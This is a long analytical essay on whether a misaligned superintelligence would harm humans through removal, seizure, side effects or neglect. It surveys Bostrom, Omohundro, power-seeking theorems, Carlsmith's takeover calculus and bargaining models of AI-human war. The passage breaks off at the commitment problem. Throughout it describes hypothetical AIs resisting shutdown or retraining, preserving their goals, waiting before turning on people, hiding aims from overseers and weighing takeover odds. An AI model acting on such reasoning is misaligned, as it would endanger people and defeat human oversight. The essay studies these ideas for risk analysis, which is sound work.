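# Would advanced AI harm humans for instrumental reasons, or only find them economically irrelevant?

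## What is in dispute?

People who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how a very powerful AI would treat humans if its goals differed from human goals. Some expect it to remove humans because they are in its way, while others expect it to have no reason to bother with them. Both camps usually assume the AI bears humans no ill will, so the dispute is about what would happen to humans if an AI much stronger than them were indifferent to them.

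Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives a reason to expect that advanced AI would harm humans. It argues that even an AI that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire as many physical resources as it could and to eliminate potential threats to itself. By contrast, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in an interview with the consulting firm BCG titled *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, said he expects superintelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another, just as politicians are interested mostly in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He pointed out that humans don't kill ants just because humans are smarter, and that all the ants on the planet still weigh about as much as all the people.

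### Goals, reasons and takeover

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone values in itself but people do to avoid trouble that would interfere with the things they value. Similarly, an AI could have people's deaths as a final goal, or it could have an instrumental reason to kill them while placing no value on their deaths. The dispute is mostly about AIs that have no final goal concerning people, good or bad.

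A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers or people in general intend. It does not have to be hostile. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines "unfriendly" AI by its negative effect on humanity, whether or not it is explicitly antagonistic. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power other than through deals that they keep. Ryan Greenblatt uses the word in roughly this way in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. An AI that gained most of the world's wealth by selling its services and honouring its contracts would not have taken over in his sense, even if people came to regret the result.

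Takeover does not by itself mean that anyone dies. But a forecast that people will survive does not rule out harm, because survivors would still be disempowered, meaning they would lose the ability to influence what happens to them. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how this could happen without hostility if an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination gained control of crucial resources and institutions. Human preferences would then stop mattering because people could no longer enforce them.

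According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could devote itself to human welfare or to counting the grains of sand on one island.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. This narrow definition helps him answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. He replies that even if such truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He admits some limits, since a very simple mind may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

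The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals an AI could have, not how likely developers are to produce them. Bostrom separately judged that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, but he wrote this years before large language models, which developers train on human writing. The thesis alone does little to settle the dispute between the two camps, because an AI that is indifferent to humans isn't necessarily dangerous to them. To argue that indifference leads to danger, Bostrom also needs instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

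### Four ways to harm people without hating them

Bostrom notes in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an AI and certainly are physical resources. These two reasons for harming people call for different protections. An AI could also cause two kinds of harm that it has no reason to want.

Removal as a rival means killing or disempowering people because they could interfere with the AI's plans, for instance by switching it off or building a competitor. The test is whether the reason would disappear if people could not interfere, so anything that made them harmless to the AI would also make them safe from this kind of attack.

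Seizure means taking the matter, land or energy that people are made of or depend on. Being harmless does not protect people from seizure, which stops only if they have nothing worth the effort of taking.

A side effect is harm that results from something the AI does but serves none of its purposes. The AI would have lost nothing if the harm had somehow not occurred and the rest of the project had gone ahead. This is not true of a seizure, in which the AI gains what people lose.

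Neglect means leaving people without income, protection or help because the AI gains nothing by providing them. There is no act to prevent, so the harm ends only when somebody starts to provide what is missing. Neglect can be hard to distinguish from a side effect. When a firm run by AIs takes a shopkeeper's customers, her lost trade is a side effect of its business. If she then cannot pay for food and nobody with the means to help does so, that is neglect. People are most exposed to neglect when they are economically irrelevant, meaning that their work is worth too little to pay for what they need.

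In October 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking told Reddit users that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project will flood an anthill without hating ants (World Economic Forum, *Stephen Hawking*, 2015). If there are people in and around the valley to be flooded, the builder can harm them in all four ways.

Suppose a few residents sabotage the diggers, and the dam builder has guards drive them out of the district. This is removal, because a fence that reliably kept them off the site would have served him just as well. The farmers on the valley floor give no trouble, but he floods them out because the reservoir needs their ground. This is seizure, because he would have left them alone if their fields had been above the waterline. Downstream, the dam blocks the fish that a village lives on. The village's hunger is a side effect, because the builder gains nothing from the missing fish and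 would sell as much electricity if they found a way round. Labourers from the hills earned wages while the dam was being built and now earn none. This is neglect, because he has taken nothing from them but has no more work for them and sees no gain in feeding them.

By these tests, Hawking's ants are victims of seizure, which matters for the reassurance Schmidhuber draws from ants. Most anthills stand where nobody wants a reservoir. The survival of ants in great numbers is good evidence that the stronger party does not go out of its way to exterminate the weaker, but it is little evidence that the weaker is safe when the stronger wants its land. The risk to humans therefore depends in large part on how much of the Earth an AI would want to build on. Schmidhuber argues in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* that most resources lie in space, not in the Earth's thin biosphere, and that the Earth receives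 less than a billionth of the sun's light. This would give an AI a reason to go elsewhere, but not necessarily a reason to leave the Earth alone, since it could use both.

One act can have several reasons behind it. If the saboteurs also farm the valley floor, a fence round the site does not save their fields. Greenblatt's account of why people might die in a takeover contains mixtures of this sort. He names three main causes:

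- Killing many people may help AIs to win power or to keep it. This is removal.
- Industrial expansion may kill people, and here the kinds mix. AIs might take the biosphere apart for energy and material, which is seizure, or kill people who mildly get in the way, which is closer to removal. They might also boil the oceans, a side effect if the heat is mere waste.
- An AI may actively want to kill people or to alter them beyond recognition. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely but not negligible, because humans are prominent in an AI's training and it might end up with preferences about them.

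An active wish of this last sort is not one of the four kinds, since it is usually a final goal about people. Greenblatt's list does not include neglect as a separate item. He asks what happens after AIs take over, but people can lose their incomes long before a takeover, or without one.

### Why the choice is not between two options

An AI could find people economically irrelevant and still have an instrumental reason to harm them. Even if their work was worth nothing to it, they could occupy land it wanted or interfere with its plans. Having no use for their labour might make it want their land all the more. An AI could also have reason to harm people while it still needed some human labour. For example, it could depend on the technicians who run its power stations while it worked to strip everyone else of influence.

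An AI may also treat people differently as its power grows. It may fight them while it is weak, because they can still stop it, and ignore them once it is strong. Greenblatt expects a takeover by less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people, because those AIs would find it harder to make success nearly certain without killing. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise conclude that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI power.

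But the order can also be reversed. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields the most decimals, and turns on them when it expects to get more by destroying them. Which order is more likely depends partly on whether people are more of a threat or more of a help to a weak AI. Harm from seizure and side effects would tend to grow with the scale of what an AI builds, even if people posed little threat to it.

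An advanced AI might also neither attack people nor be indifferent to them. It may trade with them, if each side can trust the other to keep a bargain. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* treats the question partly as one of mutual benefit between dangerous neighbours. For example, gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam close to their young, even though the young would be easy prey. Zoologists' leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. An AI may also care about people, perhaps only slightly, and spare them even if doing so somewhat hinders its other goals. If there are many AIs, some might trade with people while others seize resources from them.

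### Where the argument comes from

Much of the later discussion goes back to one remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), which he drafted as a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

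The remark is often quoted without its context, and the context changes what it supports. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that already has molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, and that may have taken only a week to get it. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. It would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, and people would have lost before they had decided to resist. The remark is therefore about seizing the matter people are made of, not about removing people as a threat, because by then nobody could interfere. Yudkowsky also left room for an exception, writing that the rearrangement is fatal if the AI does not choose with specific regard to how it affects living things and people.

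He assumed so much power partly because he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely. He also treated absolute power as a cautious engineering assumption, because a design that would hurt people if the AI had magic is a bad design. The engineering argument holds even if such jumps are unlikely, but it is advice on how to build an AI and does not predict what a less powerful one would do among rivals and human institutions.

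Yudkowsky later restated the point in economic terms, arguing that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost. He included this in a list of claims and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", which suggests that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about a later part of the argument.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that a smarter-than-human AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill a large share of people but thinks extinction is unlikely. Some economists and philosophers put more weight on trade. Others compare humanity's prospects to those of low-wage workers, whom they suppose the rich ignore.

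The participants do not always use the same words for the same harm. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that very smart AIs would rearrange the world for their own purposes and that "we die as a side effect". If the AIs kill people by using up the matter and energy that people live on, that is seizure, and people could in principle be safe if they had nothing the AIs wanted. But owning nothing would not help people if waste heat from the AIs' factories killed them.

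## Does an AI need hostility to have a reason to harm people?

An AI could have a reason to harm people without being hostile to them, but showing that it would act on that reason is much harder. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to gain power, but several further premises must hold for its reasons to harm people to outweigh its reasons not to.

### The argument step by step

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal could still be harmful. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

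Self-preservation is the easiest drive to explain. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats the example. Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring someone coffee. If a person switches it off on the way, the coffee probably won't arrive, so the robot has a reason to stop that person, even though it has no fear of death and no hostility toward them.

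The same reasoning applies to the robot's goal. If someone reprogrammed it to make tea, it would deliver less coffee, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal. Omohundro expected almost all AIs to protect their utility functions, the numerical scores they use to rank outcomes, though he allowed for exceptional systems that would try to change theirs. Resources also help, since a robot with a spare battery and some money can deliver coffee more reliably than one without.

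Bostrom generalised this. He listed five things that would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations: survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. With people added, the argument runs as follows:

1. An advanced AI has some final goal and chooses actions that serve it.
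2. For most final goals, it helps to stay in operation, to keep the goal and to have more resources.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to pursue these things, almost whatever its final goal is.
4. People can switch the AI off or change its goal, and they own and consist of resources that it could use.
5. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower people or to take what they have.

The conclusion is modest, because an AI can have a reason to harm people and a better reason not to. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom drew the stronger conclusion that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom never carefully argues for this. Bostrom claims only that one can begin to see the outlines of such an argument.

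Some philosophers dispute even the earlier steps. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports a dangerous form of convergence. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that instrumental rationality consists in taking the means to the goals one has, so an agent that drops a goal has not failed at it. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter replied that developers may well build AIs whose present preferences extend to the future, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that are not. The coffee robot example supports this reply. If the robot wants coffee to arrive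 tomorrow as well as today, it has a reason not to become a tea robot tonight, but if it only ever cares about the current cup, it has little reason to mind the change.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a proof.

A robot at a fork can turn left, where it will be switched off for good, or right, where it can choose among three other end states. Nobody knows what the robot values, so let the value of each end state be an independent draw from the same distribution, say a number between 0 and 1 with every number equally likely. Each of the four end states then has the same chance of being the best. Three of them lie to the right, so a robot that always heads for the best one turns right three times in four. It usually avoids shutdown, even though nothing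 in the set-up makes shutdown more likely to be bad than any other end state.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. In the example, the left turn offers one draw, which is worth 1/2 on average. The right turn offers the best of three draws, which is worth 3/4 on average. Their full formula is

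POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V* is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from s onward. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the agent cares more about later rewards. E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

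The theorem does not require the values to be drawn independently. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the highest value is on the right in 18 of them. In this sense "most" goals favour turning right, and Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, then the first action is optimal for at least as many of the reshuffled goals as the second.

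They apply a related result to shutdown, which they model as a state the agent can never leave. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will tend to settle in a different state, since there are usually many others available. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the maze and the ghosts stay the same but the rewards are reshuffled among the game's states. Running straight into a ghost is still a mistake under most of the resulting goals, although most of them have nothing to do with the usual score.

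The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which even superhuman trained systems rarely do in complicated environments. It also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its world, and that this world has finitely many states and the symmetry needed for relabelling. How far ahead the agent looks also matters. In the paper's small example, an agent that cares only about its next step is equally likely to go either way when rewards are drawn independently from one distribution. Finally, counting reshuffled goals predicts behaviour only if developers are about as likely to produce one goal as another, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

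Even inside the model, the more powerful position is not always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals. The same figures can arise on a map where a road north leads directly to end state X and by a long detour to Y and Z, while a road north-east leads directly to Y and Z but not to X. The northern road keeps more options open, but an agent that already knows which end state it wants has no use for the extra ones. If it takes the shortest route, it goes north only when X is the best of the three.

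The theorem by Turner and colleagues models a single agent, so it does not address effects on others. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking disempowers those agents. The theorem supports the claim that staying in operation and keeping options open helps with most goals, but it does not establish what this means for people.

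### Does counting goals predict anything?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to counting end states. (He makes much the same case in an earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.) He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If the left turn at the fork led to a hundred such states, there would be 103 end states, and the best would lie to the left about 97 per cent of the time. Either designers can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that a hundred ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, which no longer relies on the number of end states.

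This objection seriously weakens the theorem's use in forecasting, though not its mathematics, because the number of end states depends on how finely a modeller divides up the world. A defender of the theorem can reply that the futures open to a running AI differ in ways that matter to many goals, while the states in Dreamland do not. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals AIs are likely to have, and the theorem seemed to allow a prediction without such a claim.

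Thorstad also doubts that reshuffling the values an agent assigns to outcomes reveals much about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would be a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. How reassuring this is about AI depends on whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably as upbringing shaped his.

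Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and finds that much less follows than Bostrom supposed. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random value to every complete way the world could turn out. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the fork, which isn't a one-off choice because the robot that turns right gets to choose again. Gallow does find that Sia leans towards acts that give her more choices later, acts that leave less to chance, and acts that preserve her desires. But he finds no general lean towards survival, technology or resources. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, her survival may leave more to chance than her destruction would.

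Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default. Still, random desires are not very comforting. Gallow proves that when Sia faces n possible acts, the chance that she picks any given one is at least 1 in 2 to the power n − 1. If she has three possible acts and one would disempower humanity, the chance that she picks it is at least 25 per cent. With ten acts the minimum falls to 1 in 512, so this result, too, depends heavily on how one describes the options. Similarly, Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

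Tarsney tries to preserve what is true in the original idea. He defines an agent's power by the range of "lotteries" it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other position's lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. An AI's willingness to take risks for power is not trivial to know about, even though Gallow thinks some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful trivial.

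Survival fits Tarsney's definition if an agent that stays alive could always, by doing nothing, bring about what would have happened after its death. Tarsney admits that this assumption is somewhat idealised. Gallow's method rules the assumption out, because Sia may care about the difference between being switched off and sitting idle. Much of their disagreement depends on whether an AI's goals are sensitive to such differences. The coffee robot's goal is not, and the goals developers train AIs to pursue are more likely to resemble it than to resemble a random ranking of every detail in the history of the world. For AIs with goals like the coffee robot's, Tarsney's model seems the better guide, at least about survival.

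He also proves that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give it. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the other three prefers the first position, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Nobody can say which position an agent is likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

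This uncertainty shrinks as the amount of power an agent could gain grows. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so almost any goal would make that position attractive, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about AIs in a world where many parties hold power and seizing more is risky. Yudkowsky's AI with molecular nanotechnology would have a good chance of near-absolute power, which helps explain why the argument looks strongest in that case.

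### From gaining power to harming people

Thorstad separates three claims that the phrase "instrumental convergence" can cover: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue it to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

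Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other states. This example is weaker than the bank robbery, since fear of retaliation may be a state's only reason for leaving its neighbours alone.

Getting from some reason to gain power to most reason to harm people takes further premises, and critics have questioned all of them.

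To have a reason to harm people, an AI must have goals and pursue them fairly consistently. Gallow asks why smart technology needs desires when most existing technology has none, but he sets the question aside. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, says it may not be obvious that AIs will behave like agents optimising a goal. Tarsney assumes they will. He admits this is a substantive assumption, but he expects developers to build increasingly agent-like systems because an AI that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labour.

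Its goals must also be large and long-term. Gallow writes that if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources or repurpose your atoms would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Similarly, Russell's coffee robot has a reason to get past someone who is about to switch it off, but conquering the city would only delay the coffee. The premise becomes more plausible if developers give AIs open-ended tasks, such as running a company for years, where power gained early can be useful later. An AI with a short-term goal could still cause harm, for example by breaking through somebody's garden fence if that is the quickest way to the milk.

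More power for an AI need not mean less for people. Tarsney gives the example of friends who all like the same pizza toppings and would each go along with whatever any of the others suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the rest. Gallow likewise sees no reason to assume that power is zero-sum between humanity and Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent AI. But Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous between parties that want different things and will not defer to each other, because one can be sure of getting its way only if the other cannot stop it. A misaligned AI and its developers are closer to this rivalrous case, at least on whether the AI keeps running with its present goals.

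The two sides disagree most about the premise that the AI has no goal or constraint strong enough to hold it back. Thorstad distinguishes two ways this could be true, and some invented numbers illustrate them. Suppose an AI values finishing a project at 100 points. It has a 90 per cent chance of finishing if it leaves people alone and a 95 per cent chance if it first disempowers them, so disempowering them is worth 5 points. An AI that counted the harm to people as a loss of 6 points would leave them alone, but one that counted it as a loss of only 1 point would disempower them. Thorstad calls the second AI's problem "catastrophic underweighting".

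If the project were worth 1,000 points and everything else stayed the same, the gain would rise to 50 points, and an AI that counted the harm as a loss of 6 would disempower people after all. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping". It explains why the size of an AI's goals matters so much, and why the bank-robbery example is less reassuring as the prize grows. But no prize could outweigh a strict rule against harming people.

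Those who expect AIs to lack such restraint point to mistakes in training, several of which Thorstad discusses. One AI, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living human tumours so it can run more trials.

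Thorstad replies that such failures mostly come from very simple systems, and that language models understand a great deal about what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer, it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can identify the right answer, but it shows much less about what a more capable AI would do while pursuing a long task. Thorstad also notes that a system that aimed to disempower people would have a reason not to tell anyone. He argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect training to fail on the scale the argument needs, but he does not show that it will succeed. Tarsney says it is unclear whether aligning AIs reliably will be hard.

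Finally, the AI has a reason to harm people only if doing so serves it better than anything else it could do. In the example with 100 points, suppose the AI could raise its chance of finishing to 94 per cent by paying people half a point to stay out of its way. Disempowering them would then be worth only 1.5 points more than paying them, and a small risk of losing the fight could cancel that advantage. The comparison changes if the AI wants people's land and not just their cooperation, because it would then have to buy the land or find what it needs elsewhere.

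Gallow argues more generally that something useful may not be worth its costs. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Some people have objected that a superintelligence would find resources and technology much easier to get. He replies that a cost is something one does not want, so saying that costs are low for Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence, already assumes something about her desires. He is right about costs that are a matter of taste, such as a dislike of conflict, but less convincing about the chance of failure, which falls as an AI becomes more capable and matters to an agent with almost any goal.

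## When would an AI fight people rather than bargain with them?

An AI would have the most reason to fight people when it had a fair chance of winning, people could still stop it, and neither side could trust the other to keep a deal. Even enemies with opposed goals usually have some bargain that both would prefer to war. But an AI's strength may grow unusually quickly, and a party that will be much stronger next year can't easily make a credible promise to keep this year's terms.

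### The threat people pose

People can switch an AI off or retrain it only while they control the computers it runs on, but they could build a competing AI even without that control. If an AI had copied itself to machines all over the world, its developer's off switch would be less of a threat to it, but a newer model from the same developer might still threaten it.

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humanity, having just built one superintelligence, could build another if left unchecked. The second might be a match for the first even if people alone were not. He thinks it would be easier for the first AI to take people apart than to make everything it builds robust against whatever they create next.

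This argument for removing people as rivals depends on their being able to build a second superintelligence. An AI might prevent this without killing anyone, for instance by seizing the chip factories and data centres that people would need. The argument therefore supports disempowering people more strongly than killing them. Soares answers in a footnote that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt, since they would be trying to subvert the monitoring.

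The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the discussion under Soares's post that a dominant AI could police people with very few resources. Assigning several superintelligent police to every human would take little compared with keeping that human alive, and far less than a trillionth of the resources available to the AIs. The police could also run the humans' habitat. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, similarly wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion.

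Soares compares the resources needed for policing with those needed to kill people, while Shulman compares policing with the AIs' total wealth. Both could be right, because policing may take more resources than killing and still use only a tiny fraction of the AIs' wealth. A completely indifferent AI would then kill people, but a very slight reason to keep them alive would be enough to change its choice.

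Shulman's reply also assumes that capable AIs and robots are already plentiful. An AI that had just taken over might have none to spare, and Christiano accepts that such an AI might find it hard to make sure people were harmless without killing them.

### How the motive changes with strength

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) divides AIs into three groups by power. People can reliably control a low-power AI however much its interests conflict with theirs, while a high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power AIs cover a wide range of abilities around the human level. They have some chance of escaping or defeating people, but they run a serious risk if they try.

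An example with invented figures shows why the motive to remove people may peak in this middle range. Suppose an AI wants to finish a long project. People may stop it if it leaves them alone, but if it attacks them and loses, the project is over.

| The AI's strength | Chance of finishing if it leaves people alone | Chance of finishing if it attacks | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far weaker than humanity | 10% | 1% | −9 points |
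| Similar | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Far stronger | 99.9% | 99.99% | +0.09 points |

The weak AI would only hurt its chances by attacking. The far stronger AI would gain almost nothing by attacking, because people had so little chance of stopping it anyway. Soares in effect argues that 99.9 per cent is too high for an AI that leaves people free to build a rival.

A weak AI that expects to grow stronger can also cooperate and wait, as Bostrom's pi-calculating AI does. But it can't wait if its developer is about to retrain or replace it, so even a weak AI may then gamble on poor odds.

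Like Greenblatt, Christiano thinks weaker AIs are more likely to kill a great many people in a takeover. He adds that they might make threats and carry them out to force people to back down.

An AI far stronger than people could still be evenly matched with another AI, and Christiano considers conflict between such AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Building a few days faster would hardly matter to AIs as a whole, but it could decide which of two warring AIs gets most of the resources. Either might therefore take resources people need to survive, killing them as a side effect of the war. Soares replied that he does not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the dangerous period before one AI dominates would be short, but people would have little time to bargain.

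### When a takeover is worth attempting

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks what would make an attempted takeover a rational choice. Besides having consistent, long-term goals, the AI must include takeover among the plans it considers. It must also prefer its best takeover plan to the best thing it could do without taking over, which Carlsmith calls the "best benign alternative". He names five factors that decide this:

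- how much the AI values the best benign alternative (B)
- how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover (A)
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing (I, for inhibition)
- how likely it thinks the takeover is to succeed (p)
- how it values a failed attempt (F).

Carlsmith gives no formula, and he admits that separating the result of a takeover from the steps towards it is a little awkward. But if the factors simply add up, the AI attempts a takeover when

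p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > B.

Suppose A is 100, I is 10, B is 40 and F, the value of failure, is 0. The AI then needs more than a 44 per cent chance of success. Each of the following cases changes only one of these values. If the AI considers failure much worse, so that F is −50, it needs 64 per cent. If its owner is about to delete it, so that B is 5, it needs only about 6 per cent. If fighting would destroy so much that A is 50, even certain success would not make the attempt worthwhile. Carlsmith compares this last case to someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom but could only take it by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland.

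As p approaches 1, the AI's dread of failure stops mattering. Carlsmith mainly argues that the classic argument for AI risk, which he finds in Bostrom and Yudkowsky, relies heavily on takeover being this easy. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the week with his family. If conquering the world would take him away from home for a month, he would stay home and accept being slightly less sure that the paperclip exists.

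The classic argument also depends on the AI having many routes to power. If it has an inhibition against killing but a thousand ways to take over, it can probably find one that doesn't count as killing by its own definition. But if its only route is lying to its developers, an inhibition against lying may be enough to stop it. Developers therefore don't need a perfect set of inhibitions to deter an AI of middling power, though they might need one for an AI that could take over however it liked.

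One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that such AIs would place almost no value on the best benign alternative, because their goals would hardly overlap with people's and people couldn't commit in advance to sharing. In the formula, if B and F are both zero, any chance of success justifies an attempt as long as A exceeds I. Whether B must be that low depends on what people could offer and whether the AI would believe them.

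### Why war is usually a mistake for both sides

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that war destroys things, so two sides could both gain by dividing up what it would have destroyed. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this "bargaining model" to AI.

Suppose an AI and people dispute a prize worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability 0.2, and war would do 0.05 of damage to each side, whoever wins. The AI can then expect 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 from war, and people can expect 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. Both sides do better than they would by fighting if a peaceful split gives the AI anything between 0.15 and 0.25. This is true even if the AI doesn't like people or share any of their goals.

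The range is always as wide as the combined damage fighting would do to both sides, here 0.1, unless the end of the scale cuts it off. Changing the odds of winning only moves the range. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.85 to 0.95, so a peace deal would leave people between 5 and 15 per cent of the prize. If the AI were certain to win and fighting did it damage equal to one millionth of the prize, it would have no reason to leave people more than that millionth. A bargain would then protect people only to the extent that war would hurt the AI. Goldstein leaves dramatically stronger AIs out of his analysis because models of strategic conflict do not apply when one side is so much stronger, as when humans step on anthills.

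War can still break out if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 0.5 chance of winning, while people think it has a 0.2 chance. The AI will not accept a share smaller than 0.45 and people will not offer it more than 0.25, so no split satisfies both.

Goldstein expects humans and AIs to be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war, and no AI has ever fought one against humanity. Wars between humans may be a poor guide, since biological weapons might not harm an AI and attacks on computer networks might matter more than control of territory. People may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so refuse to bargain at all.

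Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone is not enough to cause war, because both sides might be uncertain in the same way and agree on the odds. War becomes more likely only when the two sides, taken together, overestimate their chances of winning. If each side underestimated its chances, the range of deals acceptable to both would widen. An AI could try to correct people's optimism by demonstrating its strength, but this might weaken it. For example, if it revealed a hole in its developer's security, the developer would close the hole.

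### Promises that a stronger AI would not keep

Two sides can agree on each side's odds of winning a war and still fight if those odds are about to change. The political scientist Robert Powell studied this commitment problem, and a two-period version shows how it works.

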